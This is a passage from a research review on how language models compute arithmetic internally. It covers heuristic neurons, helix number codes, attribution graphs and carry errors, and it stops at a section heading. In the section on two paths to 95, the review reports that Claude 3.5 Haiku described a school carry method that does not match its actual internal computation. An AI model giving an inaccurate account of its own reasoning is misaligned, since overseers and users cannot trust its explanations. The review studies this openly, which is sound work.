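A program then compared every neuron with every heuristic. One heuristic, for example, covers subtractions with an answer from 150 to 180, of which there are 4,216 using numbers from 0 to 300. To test a neuron for this heuristic, the program found the 4,216 subtractions in which the neuron raised the right answer's logit most. If at least 60 per cent of them had answers in the range, the program labelled the neuron with that heuristic. A neuron could get several labels, and 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons for each operation got at least one.

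That percentage depends a good deal on the list of heuristics, which was long and included 83 possible remainders for the answer alone. The threshold of 60 per cent is also much stricter for narrow heuristics than for broad ones. About 9 per cent of subtractions have an answer from 150 to 180, so an overlap of 60 per cent is far above chance. But about half of all problems have an even first number, so chance alone would give an overlap of about 50 per cent for that heuristic. Running the program on neurons that do not matter for arithmetic would give a useful baseline.

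Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that people chose the types and that the model may divide the task differently. Their labels also describe what a neuron responds to, but not how that response arises. A neuron that is active for both 226 − 68 and 300 − 142 must receive an input that already depends on the difference between the two numbers. Research on helical number codes and on the addition pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku examines that earlier step more closely.

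### How 158 comes out ahead

The neuron in layer 24 raises the logit of 158, but also those of the 30 other numbers from 150 to 180. Suppose that three more neurons respond to other features of the answer, and that each of the four adds 1 to the logit of every number that fits. (In the real model the amounts vary, and many more neurons take part.)

| The neuron responds to | 158 | 152 | 168 | 458 |
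|---|---|---|---|---|
| answers from 150 to 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 in the tens place | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 in the units place | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a remainder of 2 after division by 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

No other number gets more than 3, so 158 wins even though none of the four neurons singles it out.

The example also suggests why ablating a heuristic can do a lot of damage in one case and none in another. 158 ties with 458 and 758 if the range neuron is removed, and with 152 and 155 if the neuron for the units place is removed. It still ranks first if either of the other two neurons is removed.

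### Testing the labels

In their first test, Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons with a given label to zero and compared accuracy on 100 problems that fit the heuristic with accuracy on 100 that don't. On the problems that fit, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95 per cent. For most heuristics, it fell less on the other problems, so the labels help to predict which problems a neuron matters for. According to the researchers, accuracy did not fall further because some neurons miss many of the problems that fit their label, and because other heuristics still support the right answer.

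In their second test, they took one problem at a time and removed the neurons that best matched the heuristics that apply to it, by setting those neurons to zero. For comparison, they removed the same number of neurons from other heuristics. Removing the matching neurons lowered accuracy much more in all four models. In Pythia, removing 25 of them per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

The design partly guarantees this result. The researchers used the correct answer to decide which heuristics a problem fits, so the neurons they removed for "226 - 68 =" include ones that raise the logit of 158. Removing those neurons would make the model less likely to answer 158, almost regardless of what activated them. The test shows that a correct answer depends on neurons selected by their labels, but a shared procedure could still activate those neurons.

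#### What goes wrong in errors

Llama 3 8B gets 97 per cent of additions right but only 84 per cent of multiplications. To find out why it fails, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems it got right with 50 it got wrong. The problems it got wrong matched more heuristic neurons, which suggests that missing heuristics don't cause the errors. Those neurons together added slightly less to the right answer's logit, so the errors may come from too little support for the right answer. This is weak evidence, because an error depends on the gap between the logits of the right answer and the best wrong one, and the comparison covers only the right answer.

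#### When the heuristics appear in training

Nikankin and colleagues examined published copies of Pythia at intervals of 10,000 training steps, from step 23,000 to the end at step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually. At the earlier stages, neurons that kept their heuristic to the end of training accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the heuristics' total contribution. Removing the neurons that matched a problem severely damaged the model's performance at every stage.

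The researchers saw no sign of an abrupt change like grokking, but they started at the first stage of training with good arithmetic performance, so a different mechanism could have appeared and disappeared before then. Pythia is also a poor example of competent arithmetic. At the end of training, it gets 30 per cent of additions and 4 per cent of subtractions right. Its 75 per cent on division is less impressive because half of the division problems have the answer 0.

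### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

A bag of heuristics could work for only one way of writing a problem. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this in three Llama models using arithmetic written as symbols, word problems and Python code. They ranked the neurons separately for each format and kept those near the top of all three lists, which left 784 neurons for addition in Llama 3 8B.

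Once the lists included a few hundred neurons per layer, these shared neurons in the later MLPs were nearly enough on their own for addition and subtraction. Removing them did far more harm than removing the same number of random neurons. The lists overlapped most at 50 to 100 neurons per layer and less as they got longer, so the most important neurons are used for all the formats, while less important ones are more format-specific.

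Naganna and colleagues also looked at problems that a model solved in one format but not in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected over 97 per cent of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication. They infer that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from the model using a different one.

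However, the copied activations may have carried over only the finished answer. The result is good evidence that the formats share a representation of answers, but weaker evidence that they share the calculation.

The labels were less stable across formats than the neurons. Of the 784 shared neurons for addition, 190 fit no type. Among those with labels, 54 per cent had exactly the same types in all three formats, compared with only 24 per cent for subtraction. Both figures are well above chance, since shuffling the labels gave about 5 per cent and 1 per cent. The criterion is also strict, because a neuron with several types fails if it gains or loses one. Even so, the types are best read as rough descriptions, because a neuron near the 60 per cent threshold can change type while hardly changing what it does.

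*A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023) compares the 400 most important dimensions of an MLP's output in GPT-J across tasks. Problems in digits and problems in number words shared 50 per cent of these dimensions. Arithmetic shared 22 or 23 per cent with a task that only required retrieving a number from the prompt, and no more than expected by chance with questions about facts. The smaller overlap with the retrieval task is evidence against the idea that some of the overlap between formats comes from neurons that help to write any number.

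### Addition and subtraction

It is less clear whether different operations share neurons. Nikankin and colleagues found that the neurons common to two operations make up, on average, 54 per cent of the two sets combined. They call this overlap low and treat the four operations as having separate circuits. But because the sets are equal in size, about 70 per cent of each operation's neurons also belong to the other's set.

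Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found much less overlap. They ranked neurons by how well their activations distinguish between digit problems, and addition and subtraction shared only 9 to 20 per cent of the top 100 neurons in each layer. The two studies measured different things, and a neuron can affect the answer without distinguishing particular pairs of digits.

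*Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) searched for directions that control the answer in Gemma 4 12B, a model that can read both text and images. Directions found with one operation, addition or subtraction, kept on average about 77 per cent of their effect on the other. Between text and images they kept only 53 per cent, but this rose to 91 per cent after a rotation and a change of scale. However, the interventions were at layer 43 of 48, where we would expect a common code for answers even if the earlier calculations differ.

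### Heuristics as parts of something larger

Baeumel and colleagues suspect that many heuristics are fragments of a more orderly procedure that handles the units, tens and hundreds separately. A neuron that responds to answers from 900 to 999 could equally be described as detecting a 9 in the hundreds place. Similarly, a neuron that responds to answers with remainder 4 after division by 5 could be detecting a units digit of 4 or 9. In a small exploratory check, such neurons usually belonged to the group of neurons that handles the matching digit place.

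The researchers tested the groups by copying one group's activations from one sum into another. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773, so copying the units group from the second sum into the first should give 573. Llama 3 8B switched to the predicted answer in 51 per cent of cases for the units, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds. In the 70B model, the rates were between 15 and 33.5 per cent.

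This tests control directly, but the intervention is broad, since about 60 per cent of the neurons in each layer belonged to one of the groups. The groups also do not handle carrying, which some other part of the model apparently does. When the researchers copied the units group from 347 + 415 = 762 into 347 + 231, the probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, which includes the carried 1.

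*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) identified a much smaller set of neurons with a wide range of uses. The set consists of 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that help with sums of numbers from 1 to 100. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy from 95 to 24 per cent, whereas setting all the other neurons in that layer's MLP to zero cut it only to 86 per cent.

Many of the same neurons help answer questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant directions from month questions into ordinary sums, the model gave the total from the month question, or that total plus 100, more than 60 per cent of the time. Even when the model had answered the month question incorrectly, copying produced the correct total in 63 per cent of cases.

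Most of these 28 neurons would probably fit Nikankin and colleagues' list of heuristics, because they respond at regular intervals, such as every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. Two of them track whether the total is odd or even, and removing only those two shifted probability towards neighbouring answers with the wrong parity. A neuron can therefore fit a narrow description and still contribute to sums across the whole range, but this doesn't settle whether such neurons together form a rule.

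*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) partly replicates the finding in the same model. It reports that a gradient-based search, which uses less compute, recovered 17 of the 28 neurons for sums and 14 of the 15 for weekdays.

### Longer sums

All these experiments used fairly small numbers. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, asked whether a model changes its method when the numbers get longer. They gave Gemma 2 2B sums of two numbers with one to eight digits each, covering all 64 combinations of lengths, and used patching to find the important attention heads for each combination.

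The combinations fell into three groups: numbers of equal length, sums in which one number has a single digit, and all the rest. Sums tended to use similar heads within a group and noticeably different ones between groups. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model switches between algorithms, though they call the evidence preliminary. Their leading example contrasts four-digit and eight-digit addition. It fits the grouping badly, because sums of two four-digit numbers and of two eight-digit numbers both belong to the equal-length group.

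The study also left out the MLPs, on the assumption that attention heads carry out the algorithm. But in the circuit Nikankin and colleagues found, the heads mainly fetch the numbers and the MLPs do the calculation. Gemma 2 splits numbers into single digits, so in a longer sum the heads have to fetch digits from different positions even if the calculation is the same. The changes might therefore be in how the model gathers the digits rather than how it adds them.

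Rai and colleagues found separate circuits for several variants of addition in Llama 3.1 8B, then tested each circuit on another variant. In three of the five pairs of variants, each circuit also explained the other variant. In the other two pairs, only one circuit did. For example, the circuit for adding three numbers also explained adding two, but not the reverse.

If models do change their methods, they might generalise less well. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) reports that the consistency of a model's circuit across subtasks helps to predict how well the model handles longer or differently structured problems. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) found that addition was nearly perfect up to the longest numbers in a model's training data and collapsed beyond them. Six remedies from earlier work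 extended the range, but addition still collapsed beyond it.

Barman and colleagues take this collapse as a sign that the models have not learned the rule for addition. One would expect it from heuristics that cover only familiar numbers. But a single mechanism used for all the shorter sums could also fail if it received digits from unfamiliar positions, so the collapse alone does not show that the models had a list of heuristics.

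### One heuristic, one operation and addition in general

The answers to the four questions depend on the pattern. One pattern is the single heuristic "a subtraction with a result from 150 to 180 leads to an answer in that range". The neurons with this label are a plausible but imperfect common factor. Breadth is limited, because a neuron can receive the label while missing up to 40 per cent of the cases. Selectivity is fair, because removing a heuristic's neurons usually harms problems that fit the heuristic more than problems that don't. Control is untested, because the patches used to rank the neurons measured how strongly each one affected the answer, not whether it pushed the answer into the range its label predicts. Coverage is poor, as expected of a heuristic, because a range of 31 numbers includes 30 wrong answers.

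For one operation, such as "a − b leads to the difference between a and b", the 3,200 neurons account for most of the behaviour as measured by logits. They are not a common factor, because different problems depend on different neurons in the set. The attention heads that bring the two numbers to the equals sign are better candidates, since every subtraction seems to use them, but they move the numbers without subtracting them. Selectivity is weak, because the other operations also use these heads and most of the 3,200 neurons. Control is moderate, since copying one digit's group in Llama 3 8B produced the predicted answer in about 20 to 50 per cent of subtractions.

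The evidence for a shared mechanism is better for addition in general, provided the numbers are small. Sums written in symbols, words or code depend on many of the same neurons, and ordinary sums use the same 28 neurons in layer 18 as questions about months, weekdays and hours. Copying a total from a month question into a sum is also a good test of whether that total controls the answer, because the model then gives a number that appears in neither prompt. Researchers have tested few unrelated tasks, so it is hard to judge whether the neurons are specific to arithmetic. Whether they account for sums of larger numbers is also doubtful. When researchers left only the 28 neurons active in that layer's MLP, most of the additional errors came from sums of two large numbers, and nobody has traced a mechanism that carries digits through sums of any length.

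## Tracing how language models represent and combine numbers

When a language model completes "226 - 68 =", some mechanism must combine 226 and 68 before a neuron that responds to answers from 150 to 180 can become active. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides research on this calculation into work that finds evidence of an algorithm and work that finds a bag of heuristics. The case for an algorithm begins with how language models represent numbers.

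### Numbers as sums of waves

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2-XL on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93" until it answered 99.74 per cent of new questions correctly. They then calculated how each of its 48 layers changed the logits of the possible answers. Some layers mainly raised the logits of numbers close to the correct answer, 108. Others raised the logits of every even number, or of every number ending in 8.

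Both effects are waves along the number line, some slow and some fast. A slow wave with a period of 520 that peaks at 108 is only 0.007 per cent lower at 107, so it gives only the rough size of the answer. A wave with a period of 2 rules out 107 but not 106. In this example, the five strongest waves together were enough to single out 108. When Zhou and colleagues filtered waves out of the model, they found that it relied on slow waves from its MLPs and fast waves from its attention layers.

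The model had learned these waves from ordinary text. When the same network was trained from random weights only on sums, it showed no sign of the fast waves and was less accurate. Given the number embeddings of a pretrained model, it got every test sum right.

However, waves in a model's embeddings are weak evidence by themselves. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. They also trained a transformer and an LSTM on the same text. The LSTM had the stronger period-10 wave, but a linear probe on the LSTM's embeddings identified a number's last digit no better than chance. The transformer's probe scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

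A strong period-10 wave means only that the average embeddings of numbers ending in 0, 1, 2 and so on are far apart. If the numbers within each group are spread even more widely, the groups overlap and are hard to separate. To find out whether a model uses its waves, researchers have to intervene on them.

### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, did this in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Nikankin and colleagues had classified neurons in the first two of these models and in a close relative of the third. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models represent a number a as

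helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The bracket contains nine values: a, and two for each period T. The matrix C, which is fitted to the model's activations, converts these values into a vector in the residual stream. The two values for each period place the number on a circle, a/T of a turn from the start, while the value a places it along a line. Combining a circle with the line gives a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase.

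In this code, a model could add 36 and 59 by adding their positions on each circle and dropping any whole turns:

| Part of the code | 36 | 59 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| circle with period 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| circle with period 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 |
| circle with period 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 |
| circle with period 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 |
| line | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The model has no separate step for carrying. The circles represent 95 and 195 identically, because all four periods divide 100, so the model needs the line or something like it to distinguish larger totals. This may be why Feucht and colleagues sometimes got a total 100 too high when they copied a total from a month question into an ordinary sum.

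The line alone would not be enough for accurate addition either. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a straight line fitted GPT-J's number vectors almost perfectly (R² = 0.997). But adding numbers by their positions on that line gave the right answer for fewer than 20 per cent of sums with answers up to 100, while GPT-J itself got over 80 per cent right. A tiny error on the line turns 95 into 96, but those numbers are half a turn apart on the circle with period 2.

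To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a model on a sum with a different first number and replaced the activation at that number with the vector the formula gives for a. They measured how much this raised the logit of a + b. The table gives the results for GPT-J at the layer where each patch worked best.

| What they patched in | Rise in the logit of a + b |
|---|---|
| the real activation for a | 8.34 |
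| the helix | 7.21 |
| the circles without the line | 6.83 |
| the nine directions in which real activations vary most | 6.13 |
| a polynomial in a | 3.09 |

The helix also outperformed those nine directions on numbers that the researchers had left out when fitting C, so the formula generalises beyond the vectors used to fit it. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, the patch stopped working. Removing the helix from the activation did about as much damage as removing the whole activation. Removing a dormant direction would not do this, so GPT-J normally uses these directions when it adds.

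The helix captures only part of how GPT-J represents numbers. It did worse than the nine directions when GPT-J had to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve x − a = 0. GPT-J's vectors also change abruptly at 100, which suggests that it represents three-digit numbers differently. Results for problems like 36 + 59 may therefore not carry over to problems like 226 − 68.

### From two helices to one

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds with a version of the Clock, the method of adding angles that Nanda and colleagues found in modular-addition networks:

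1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own positions.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 read that helix and raise the logit of the answer.

The activations at the last position come to resemble the helix for a + b, as they should if this account is right. At some layers, the helix's nine values restored the answer better than the 27 directions in which the activations vary most. Neurons before layer 19 should also respond mainly to waves in a and b, and later neurons to waves in a + b. The researchers found this pattern in the 4,587 most important neurons, about 1 per cent of the total. When they replaced those neurons' inputs with fitted waves, the model kept roughly three quarters of the accuracy it had with the real inputs.

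GPT-J's errors also fit the proposed code. When the model gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7 per cent of cases and 10 too high in 27.9 per cent. Numbers that differ by 10 are at the same point on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, and a tenth of a turn apart on the circle with period 100. Answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the last digits required a carry, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that the model failed to carry. According to *Close enough?* (2026), Štefánik and colleagues could predict how accurate a model's arithmetic is from how closely its output representation follows sine waves.

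The third step is unexplained. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use the same trigonometric identities as the modular-addition networks, but they could not isolate that calculation. They still consider the helix for a + b compelling evidence that all three models use the Clock. That conclusion is premature, since any method of adding that stores its result in this code would produce the same helix. The evidence shows that the models share a code for the two numbers and the answer, but not yet that they share a method for computing the answer. The helix for a + b also fitted less well in Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers suspect that this model uses other algorithms too.

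Feucht and colleagues explain part of the missing step for Llama 3.1 8B. They sorted the 28 neurons that help with both sums and calendar questions into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group writes to the circle with the same period. For "four hours after 18:00", the outputs of each group's neurons add up to a vector that points roughly to the position of 22 on that circle.

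Each neuron in this model computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one through a non-linear function, and multiplies the results. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one sum depends on the starting hour, day or month and the other on how far to count on, so the neuron can produce the product of the two used in the identities. This division appears only in the calendar questions. In plain addition problems, both weighted sums in every neuron respond to both numbers.

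Feucht and colleagues also tested whether circles found with plain sums control the answers to calendar questions. In "What is four months after March?", the internal total is 7, which later layers turn into July. Moving the activations to the positions for 6 should give June. Such edits shifted probability towards the predicted answers for months, weekdays and hours. However, the researchers had to make the waves ten times their natural size, so these directions may not be enough on their own to override the rest of the network.

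### Building an attribution graph

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, started from individual prompts instead of from a formula. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain the method:

1. Train a large set of features to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs, with as few features as possible active at once. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. For Claude 3.5 Haiku the set had 30 million features.
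2. Put the features in place of the MLPs. The result is called a replacement model.
3. For one prompt, add error terms that make up the difference between the features' output and that of the real MLPs, and fix the attention weights at their original values. The replacement model now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
4. Calculate how much each feature contributes directly to each later one. The contribution of feature s to feature t is aₛ · wₛₜ, where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is the combined weight of the direct paths between them.
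5. Draw the features as points and the contributions as arrows, then remove the least important ones. Typically this leaves a tenth of the points and about 80 per cent of the explained behaviour.

The resulting attribution graph shows what information attention moved, but not why the model attended to the positions it came from. The error terms are unexplained and can be large. Without them, the best replacement for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50 per cent of test prompts.

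Even an exact match on one prompt does not guarantee that the replacement works the same way as the original. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. They found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter.

### Two paths to 95

In the graph for 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 leads to another for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which leads to a feature for totals near 92. The other path finds the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 leads to another for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which leads to a feature for totals ending in 5.

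One path estimates the sum as 92, and the other determines that it ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The estimate can be off by as much as 4 in either direction without changing the answer, so the model needs no separate step for carrying the 1.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools, in which you add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens. The graph for the answer in that conversation had the same features as the graph for the sum alone. The model does combine the 6 and the 9, as it said, but the graph contains an estimate of the total instead of a carried 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do them by a separate process. A model's own explanation is therefore poor evidence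 of which rule it tacitly follows, even when the rule it states gives the right answer.

### An addition feature that predicts a year

The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active in texts that contain no written sum. Lindsey and colleagues found it in the following places, among others:

- a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes should end at minute 45
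- a column of monthly costs that rises by roughly $9,000, where the entry after $26,880 begins with 35
- a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the next token is the year of publication

The journal publishes one volume a year. Volume 1 would have appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The attribution graph for this citation contains five features that also appear in the graphs for plain sums, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

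Suppressing the feature for 6 and 9 changed the model's prediction. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

This is unusually direct evidence of a common factor. The feature for the pattern "a 6 and a 9 lead to a last digit of 5" is active well beyond text worded as a sum, and the swap shows that it controls the last digit. The swap also left the decade unchanged, which is some evidence that the feature's effect is selective.

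The researchers found these texts by looking for places where the feature is active, so their search doesn't show how often the model adds a 6 and a 9 without it. To measure that, they would need to start with a wide range of hidden sums and check how many use the feature. They report the swap for only one citation.

The pattern is also narrow, since only 200 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 combine a last digit of 6 with a last digit of 9. Lindsey and colleagues describe the feature as part of a look-up table. A full table for last digits needs 55 entries like this one if order does not matter. The model may use each entry in many contexts, but the entries are still separate.

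The model can also use the result of an entry as a step in a longer calculation. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 make the model more likely to say "9", but they also feed into features that lead to the correct answer, 27. Features that detect the type of expression seem to steer the model toward 27.

### Waves and heuristics in the same neurons

The neuron types that Nikankin and colleagues found are partly what one would expect if neurons took a helix as input. Suppose a neuron takes as input the period-10 wave that peaks at answers ending in 5, and activates only when the wave is above 0.9. The wave is 1 for those answers and 0.81 for answers ending in 4 or 6, so the neuron responds only to answers ending in 5, which would count as a remainder heuristic.

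A second neuron might apply the same threshold to a period-100 wave that peaks at 65. For answers below 100, it would respond only from 58 to 72, so it would count as a range heuristic. Both neurons' labels would be accurate, but they would not show that the neurons read parts of the same code.

The location of the heuristic neurons also fits this reading. Nikankin and colleagues found them in the second half of the network, where the answer is forming or already present. Naganna and colleagues applied the same labels to neurons that Llama 3 8B uses for sums in several formats. For sums written in symbols, over four times as many labels describe the answer as describe just one of the two numbers. Many of these neurons probably belong to the stage that reads the total, and that stage could come after either a bag of heuristics or a single procedure.

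The two path types in Claude 3.5 Haiku also resemble the range and remainder neurons, though the features in an attribution graph are not the original model's neurons. The paths that estimate size correspond to slow waves and ranges, and those that compute the last digit correspond to fast waves and remainders. Zhou and colleagues found a similar division in GPT-2-XL but attributed the fast waves mainly to attention, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark found that MLPs do most of the combining in GPT-J.

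Researchers still disagree about what mechanism combines the two numbers. Nikankin and colleagues infer from the many separate contributions that there is no single algorithm, but the Clock also adds up separate contributions, one from each circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark infer the Clock from how the model represents the result, although heuristics could produce the same representation. Their fitted waves explain most of the input to the important neurons in GPT-J but leave about a quarter of the performance unaccounted for. They also acknowledge that Nikankin and colleagues found neurons in Llama with patterns unlike those in GPT-J.

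The carrying experiment by Baeumel and colleagues offers a way to compare two of the accounts. Across 200 pairs of sums, copying the activity of units neurons from one sum into the other made the model favour answers without the carry, such as 572 in place of 578. A model that kept a rough estimate near 578 and changed the last digit to 2 should instead favour 582, which is closer to 578 than 572 is.

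This is only weak evidence that Llama 3 8B represents numbers as separate digits, because for some pairs the answer without a carry is also the closer one. Sorting the pairs by distance would make the test more decisive.

### Errors close to a carry

Other evidence comes from longer sums, which many models write one digit at a time from left to right. These models have to compute whether to carry into a digit before they have written the digits to its right.

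Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B with sums of three ten-digit numbers. They define a *carry potential*, which adds up what the columns to the right contribute:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …

Here r₁ is the total of the next column to the right, r₂ the total of the one after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1.

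Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates Φ with some random error and then rounds it down to get the carry. A small error doesn't change the carry when Φ is 1.51, but when Φ is 1.98 it can turn a carry of 1 into a carry of 2. Consistent with this, the model's mistakes were concentrated where Φ was near a whole number, and its last-layer activations shifted gradually as Φ increased.

The model seems to combine a column's exact total with a rough estimate of everything to the right of that column, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku combines a last digit with a rough size. The evidence comes mostly from decoding and error patterns, so it does not establish that one component estimates Φ for every column.

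Larger models make similar mistakes. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models from 2025 on long additions and found that they often misaligned the numbers or carried incorrectly when a column's sum was close to 10, for example carrying when it was 9. These two errors made up 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's and 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

The close-carry errors largely fit a model in which each close carry fails independently with probability p. A sum with n close carries then avoids such errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 2 per cent, a sum with ten close carries has an 82 per cent chance of avoiding these errors. A single unreliable mechanism used for every carry would produce this pattern, but so would several equally unreliable mechanisms.

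### Answers in one step

The research on the helix and the two paths covers small sums that a model answers in a single forward pass, and the models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. A model that writes out its working can add one column, read the result and go on to the next, so it can follow a procedure that no single pass contains. The look-up table for last digits found in Claude 3.5 Haiku is therefore weak evidence about the limits of models that work in many steps.

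Those limits have since expanded considerably. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude's help, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, so the proof's correctness does not depend on how the model adds two numbers.

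## Whether many narrow detectors can amount to one rule

Nikankin and colleagues find that language models use many narrow neurons for arithmetic, and infer that the models rely on a bag of heuristics. The neurons in a modular-addition network are also narrow, each inactive for about half of all sums, yet researchers say the network as a whole uses an algorithm. Something other than the narrowness of single neurons must therefore distinguish the two cases.

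### A tidy set and a patchy one

When a detector for answers from 150 to 159 and a detector for answers that end in 8 are both active, only 158 fits both. An engineer could cover every answer from 0 to 999 with 100 detectors for ranges of ten and 10 for last digits. If each active detector adds 1 to the logit of every number that fits it, the right answer always gets 2 and no other number gets more than 1.

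Now suppose that the last-digit detectors stay the same but the ranges have gaps, overlaps and exceptions. Two detectors cover 170–179, none covers 340–349, and an extra one responds only when the answer is 345. The two sets behave as follows:

| Test | Tidy set | Patchwork |
|---|---|---|
| remove a detector for 150–159 | ten answers fail | ten answers fail |
| remove a detector for 170–179 | ten answers fail | no answers fail |
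| remove the detector that covers 345 | ten answers fail | one answer fails |
| try new sums that come to 342 | right | a guess among numbers ending in 2 |
| try new sums that come to 1,004 | a guess among numbers ending in 4 | a guess among numbers ending in 4 |

Telling the tidy set from the patchwork takes many ablations and new sums from all over the familiar range. Removing only the detector for 150–159 would not be enough, nor would testing only answers above 999. In the tidy set, a detector's label is enough to predict exactly which answers will fail without it, while in the patchwork the prediction also depends on which other detectors cover each answer. Llama 3 8B looks more like the patchwork, since its neurons can miss many of the problems that fit their labels.

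Even the tidy set does not meet Davies's standard for a single rule. If the engineer made the detector for 150–159 promote 160–169 instead, ten answers would change and the other 990 would stay the same. The set is like Davies's reading system, Syst, which has 15 components for 15 rules. The set has 110 small rules that happen to fit together well. Its detectors also respond to an answer that something else has already computed, so a common factor for all the sums would have to come earlier in the computation.

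### Neurons as slices of an area

The neurons in a modular-addition network are more closely related than the detectors in the tidy set. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied transformers with constant attention that add modulo 59 by the Pizza method. As in the networks of He and colleagues, each neuron's output phase is about double its input phase φ, so all the neurons at one frequency w follow the same formula with different values of φ. Adding up their outputs approximates an integral, the area under a curve:

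∫ max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

The integral covers one full turn of φ, and each neuron supplies a thin rectangle of the area. The result is two thirds of the Clock's score for answer c. (In the network, a factor that depends on a − b multiplies all the rectangles equally.)

With just 12 neurons, whose phases are 30 degrees apart, the calculation is short enough to follow. Take a sum for which one neuron is at the peak of its wave. Seven neurons are silent, and the other five contribute these amounts to the score of the right answer:

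1 + 0.43 + 0.43 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 1.37 (before rounding)

Multiplying by the width of each rectangle, 0.52 radians, gives 0.72, close to the exact area of 0.67. A different sum might turn the waves by 30 degrees, and each of the five contributions would then come from the neighbouring neuron.

Two of the five active neurons count against the right answer, so someone who labelled these neurons one at a time would find a collection of unreliable heuristics. But no neuron is responsible for its own set of answers. Removing one slightly lowers the scores of many sums. On this account, an evenly spaced half of a large group could replace the whole group, which would be impossible if each neuron handled separate sums.

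In the main network that Yip and colleagues analysed, the rectangles at one frequency are 0.054 radians wide on average. A rectangle of that width contributes at most about 8 per cent of the right answer's score at that frequency. Together, the rectangles differ from the exact integrals by 3 to 5 per cent.

The Pizza method has trouble with opposite numbers. The networks compensate with a second, weaker wave at twice the main frequency, which raises the right answer's score in just those cases. This wave explains why the main network's logits fit the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula (98 against 86 per cent of the variance). The second wave is a kind of patch, but it is not a list of exceptions, because about 84 per cent of neurons in the trained networks have the same one.

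Some networks were less regular. Of 151 networks that started from different random weights, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. Another 27 had mismatched frequencies in fewer than ten of their 512 neurons.

### Schröder's objection

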